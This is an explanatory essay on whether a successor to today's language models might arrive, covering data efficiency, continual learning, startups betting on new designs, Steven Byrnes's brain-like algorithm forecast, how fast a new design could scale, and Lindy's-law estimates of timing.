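A breakthrough in data efficiency would be the cheapest kind to detect, because a team can train on 100 million tokens with a modest budget. The best methods so far have improved data efficiency five- to tenfold at that scale. A jump to 100-fold would be a clear sign of a breakthrough, even if it took a lot of compute.

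Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the deepest problem with AI models is that they generalize far worse than people do. He compared the models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a worse career than a talented student who practiced for 100 hours.

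Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected a return to research "just with big computers". He thought another 100-fold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

In the interview, Sutskever also expects reinforcement learning to improve when models can judge partway through a task how well it is going. A model could learn the same things without this ability, only more slowly, so the ability would be a compute multiplier. Sutskever thinks poor generalization is a more basic problem than slow learning.

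### Learning after training

Developers normally fix a language model's parameters when training ends. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, once thought scaling it up might produce human-level AI by 2025. He now thinks the missing ability is learning on the job, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026).

Tworek wants an architecture with a built-in way of deciding what to keep from experience. Current models have two substitutes. A model can use new information in its prompt, but it loses it when the conversation ends or the software shortens the text. Developers can also fine-tune the model on new data, but this takes many examples and may erase older skills.

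The convergence evidence has almost no bearing on whether a model could keep getting better at a job for months after training. Matched comparisons measure loss when training ends, so they would not capture that later improvement.

But learning on the job may not require a new architecture. A reader of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* suggests that a million copies of a model could work for a week, and the developer could then train the next model on the copies' experience. Byrnes replies that a model trained on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and eventually get worse.

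A simple calculation supports part of this worry. If a model writes each text x with probability p(x), the expected loss of a model q on those texts is −Σ p(x) ln q(x), which is lowest when q = p. A model therefore has nothing to learn from its own unfiltered output. New information has to come from outside, such as from a program crash, an experiment or a person's correction. Another reader points out that agents doing real work would collect this kind of information. That answers the worry well for tasks with clear results, but less well for work in which mistakes go unnoticed for years.

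An early sign would be a model whose success rate in an unfamiliar job kept rising over weeks of use, with no loss of older skills and no retraining by its developer. Forecasters would have no obvious way to convert this into a compute multiplier, but those who track the length of tasks that AI can complete might see it as a change in the trend.

### The companies betting on something new

Several well-known researchers have started companies to look for a successor to today's language models. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, surveys many of them. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) and The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* cover others. The figure for Core Automation comes from Axios (2026).

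| Company | Founder or leading figure | Money | Main bet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly at Meta | Over $1 billion | Models that predict how the world changes | Transformer |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly at Google DeepMind | Over $1 billion | Reinforcement learning without human data | Transformer |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek, formerly at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, formerly at Google | Seeking up to $500 million | Continual learning from 100 times less data | Axios, The Decoder |
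| Flapping Airplanes | Not given | $180 million | Human-like data efficiency | The Decoder |
| Adaption Labs | Sara Hooker, formerly at Cohere | $50 million | Adapting to each task without changing parameters | Kahn |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao, formerly at Google DeepMind | $13.5 million | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | Transformer |

Most of these bets are more about how a model learns, or what it learns from, than about its architecture. Core Automation is a partial exception because it also wants architectures that scale better than the Transformer, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Its founders don't insist on abandoning the Transformer.

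LeCun has long argued that scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI. His alternative predicts a compressed summary of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels, so it can ignore irrelevant details. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, expects the answer to combine deep learning with something else. Unreasonable Labs is trying one such combination.

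Evidence is mixed on whether language models already learn how the world works. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. In another experiment, a model gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York City, but the map implied by its internal activity contained impossible routes. The second result suggests that a model can predict well without representing the world accurately.

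Large investments in a new approach don't show that it will work, and founders who are raising money have a reason to call the current one a dead end. But some people inside the leading companies also take seriously the possibility that the current approach isn't enough. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026 (eWeek, *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*, 2026) and will study new architectures there. More people are now exploring designs that the matched comparisons didn't cover.

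### Byrnes's case for a brain-like design

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the most radical prediction, which combines several kinds of breakthrough. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and Byrnes thinks it is roughly a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing and can learn language, physics or how to run a company. The brain's design also has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm exists that nobody has yet worked out.

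Byrnes argues that the scaling curves of current models would be irrelevant if AI researchers made such a breakthrough. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system would then require one gaming GPU and a thousandth of the compute developers used to train language models in 2022. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time.

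The gap would be so short because this system would have to work everything out from experience, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess, instead of starting by imitating human text. Most of the difficulty would be in reaching human level, and going further would mainly take more training. Byrnes expects human-level AI in 5 to 25 years.

The brain is strong evidence that much better data efficiency is possible, but weaker evidence about compute. One commenter estimates that a human lifetime takes very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, about half of Chinchilla's training compute. A thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute would be about 500 times less than that lifetime estimate. Another reader thinks that the cortex does much the same thing as a Transformer and that the important differences lie in other parts of the brain. If so, the next advance could add to language models rather than replace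 them.

We also can't infer from the brain when somebody will find the algorithm. Neuroscientists have looked for it for decades, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake. The essay's few counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, which could have come many years earlier. Byrnes thinks language models will only be an ordinary research tool and won't find the algorithm by themselves.

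In early 2026, Byrnes withdrew one part of the argument, the prediction that language models would plateau, reasoning that they could keep improving in some ways without ever matching people in others. The revised view is more plausible than the original but harder to test, since better benchmark scores no longer count against it.

Byrnes also expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until less than two years before superintelligence, so a lack of early signs is only weak evidence against the theory. The closest thing to an early sign would be a small system that learned, from little data and on cheap hardware, to do something that large language models can't.

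### How fast could a new design be scaled up?

About five years passed between the Transformer's invention in 2017 and ChatGPT's release in 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, Scott Alexander argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that they wouldn't have to wait to scale up the next design because the chips already exist.

At 5× a year, the industry takes 8.6 years to grow its training runs from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOPs. A company that already owned enough chips could cover the same range in three steps of 100× each, which would take a year if each step took four months.

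Past progress may have been smooth partly because of this difference. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew gradually because training budgets grew gradually. Within a year or two of its discovery, a new design with a much better exponent could deliver a gain that builds up over many orders of magnitude of compute, like the 130× in the table above.

Moonshot's experience suggests that a modest design change can be scaled up quickly. The company presented Kimi Linear in 2025 and by July 2026 had used the same kind of recurrent layer in the far larger Kimi K3. A stranger design would probably take longer, because engineers would have to write new software and find new training settings.

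A new design might also suit existing chips badly. Hooker argued in a 2020 paper, "The Hardware Lottery", that ideas in AI often succeed because they fit the available hardware. Anil similarly argues that an architecture has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real machines. If a design used chips a twentieth as efficiently as a Transformer, it would have to need 20 times fewer FLOPs just to match the Transformer.

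### Estimating when from the age of past ideas

Alexander also uses Lindy's law to estimate how long the wait for a new paradigm might be. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last for about as long again.

Suppose that the current paradigm will last T years in total and that we are looking at it at a random moment in that period. The fraction f of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If its age is a, then T = a/f. It ends within the next x years if a/f is at most a + x, so f must be at least a/(a + x). The probability of that is

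1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

This equals one half when x = a and one quarter when x = a/3. The Transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of something equally revolutionary within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large change within about five years. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the Transformer's successor takes more than 81 years to arrive.

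The result depends heavily on which past event we count from. These rows use dates from Alexander's own list:

| Most recent advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
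| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

Another assumption is that calendar time is the right measure. Alexander argues that growing numbers of researchers roughly cancel out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and that AI's help will speed up discovery. If discoveries instead depend on total research effort, and that effort doubles every three years, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within 1.1 years and a 50% chance within 2.7. But much of the added effort goes into improving language models, and that work may do little to produce a replacement for them. If ideas are also getting harder to find, the wait could be longer than Alexander's figures.

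The near-equal performance of different architectures shouldn't lower the estimate much further, because the calculation already includes nine years in which nothing replaced the Transformer. The estimate could be too low if someone has already published the next breakthrough and nobody has noticed.

A new paradigm also might not be enough for human-level AI. Alexander's 25% figure applies to someone who thinks exactly one advance is missing. If two were needed, the chance of having both within three years would be well below 25%.

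Alexander adds that companies have little reason to risk a new approach while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, they would try the alternatives they already had, and progress would probably resume from the same level at about the same rate. That is plausible if the successor comes from the leading labs and inherits their data and software. It's much less plausible for the system Byrnes describes, which a small group could build on cheap hardware while language models were still improving.
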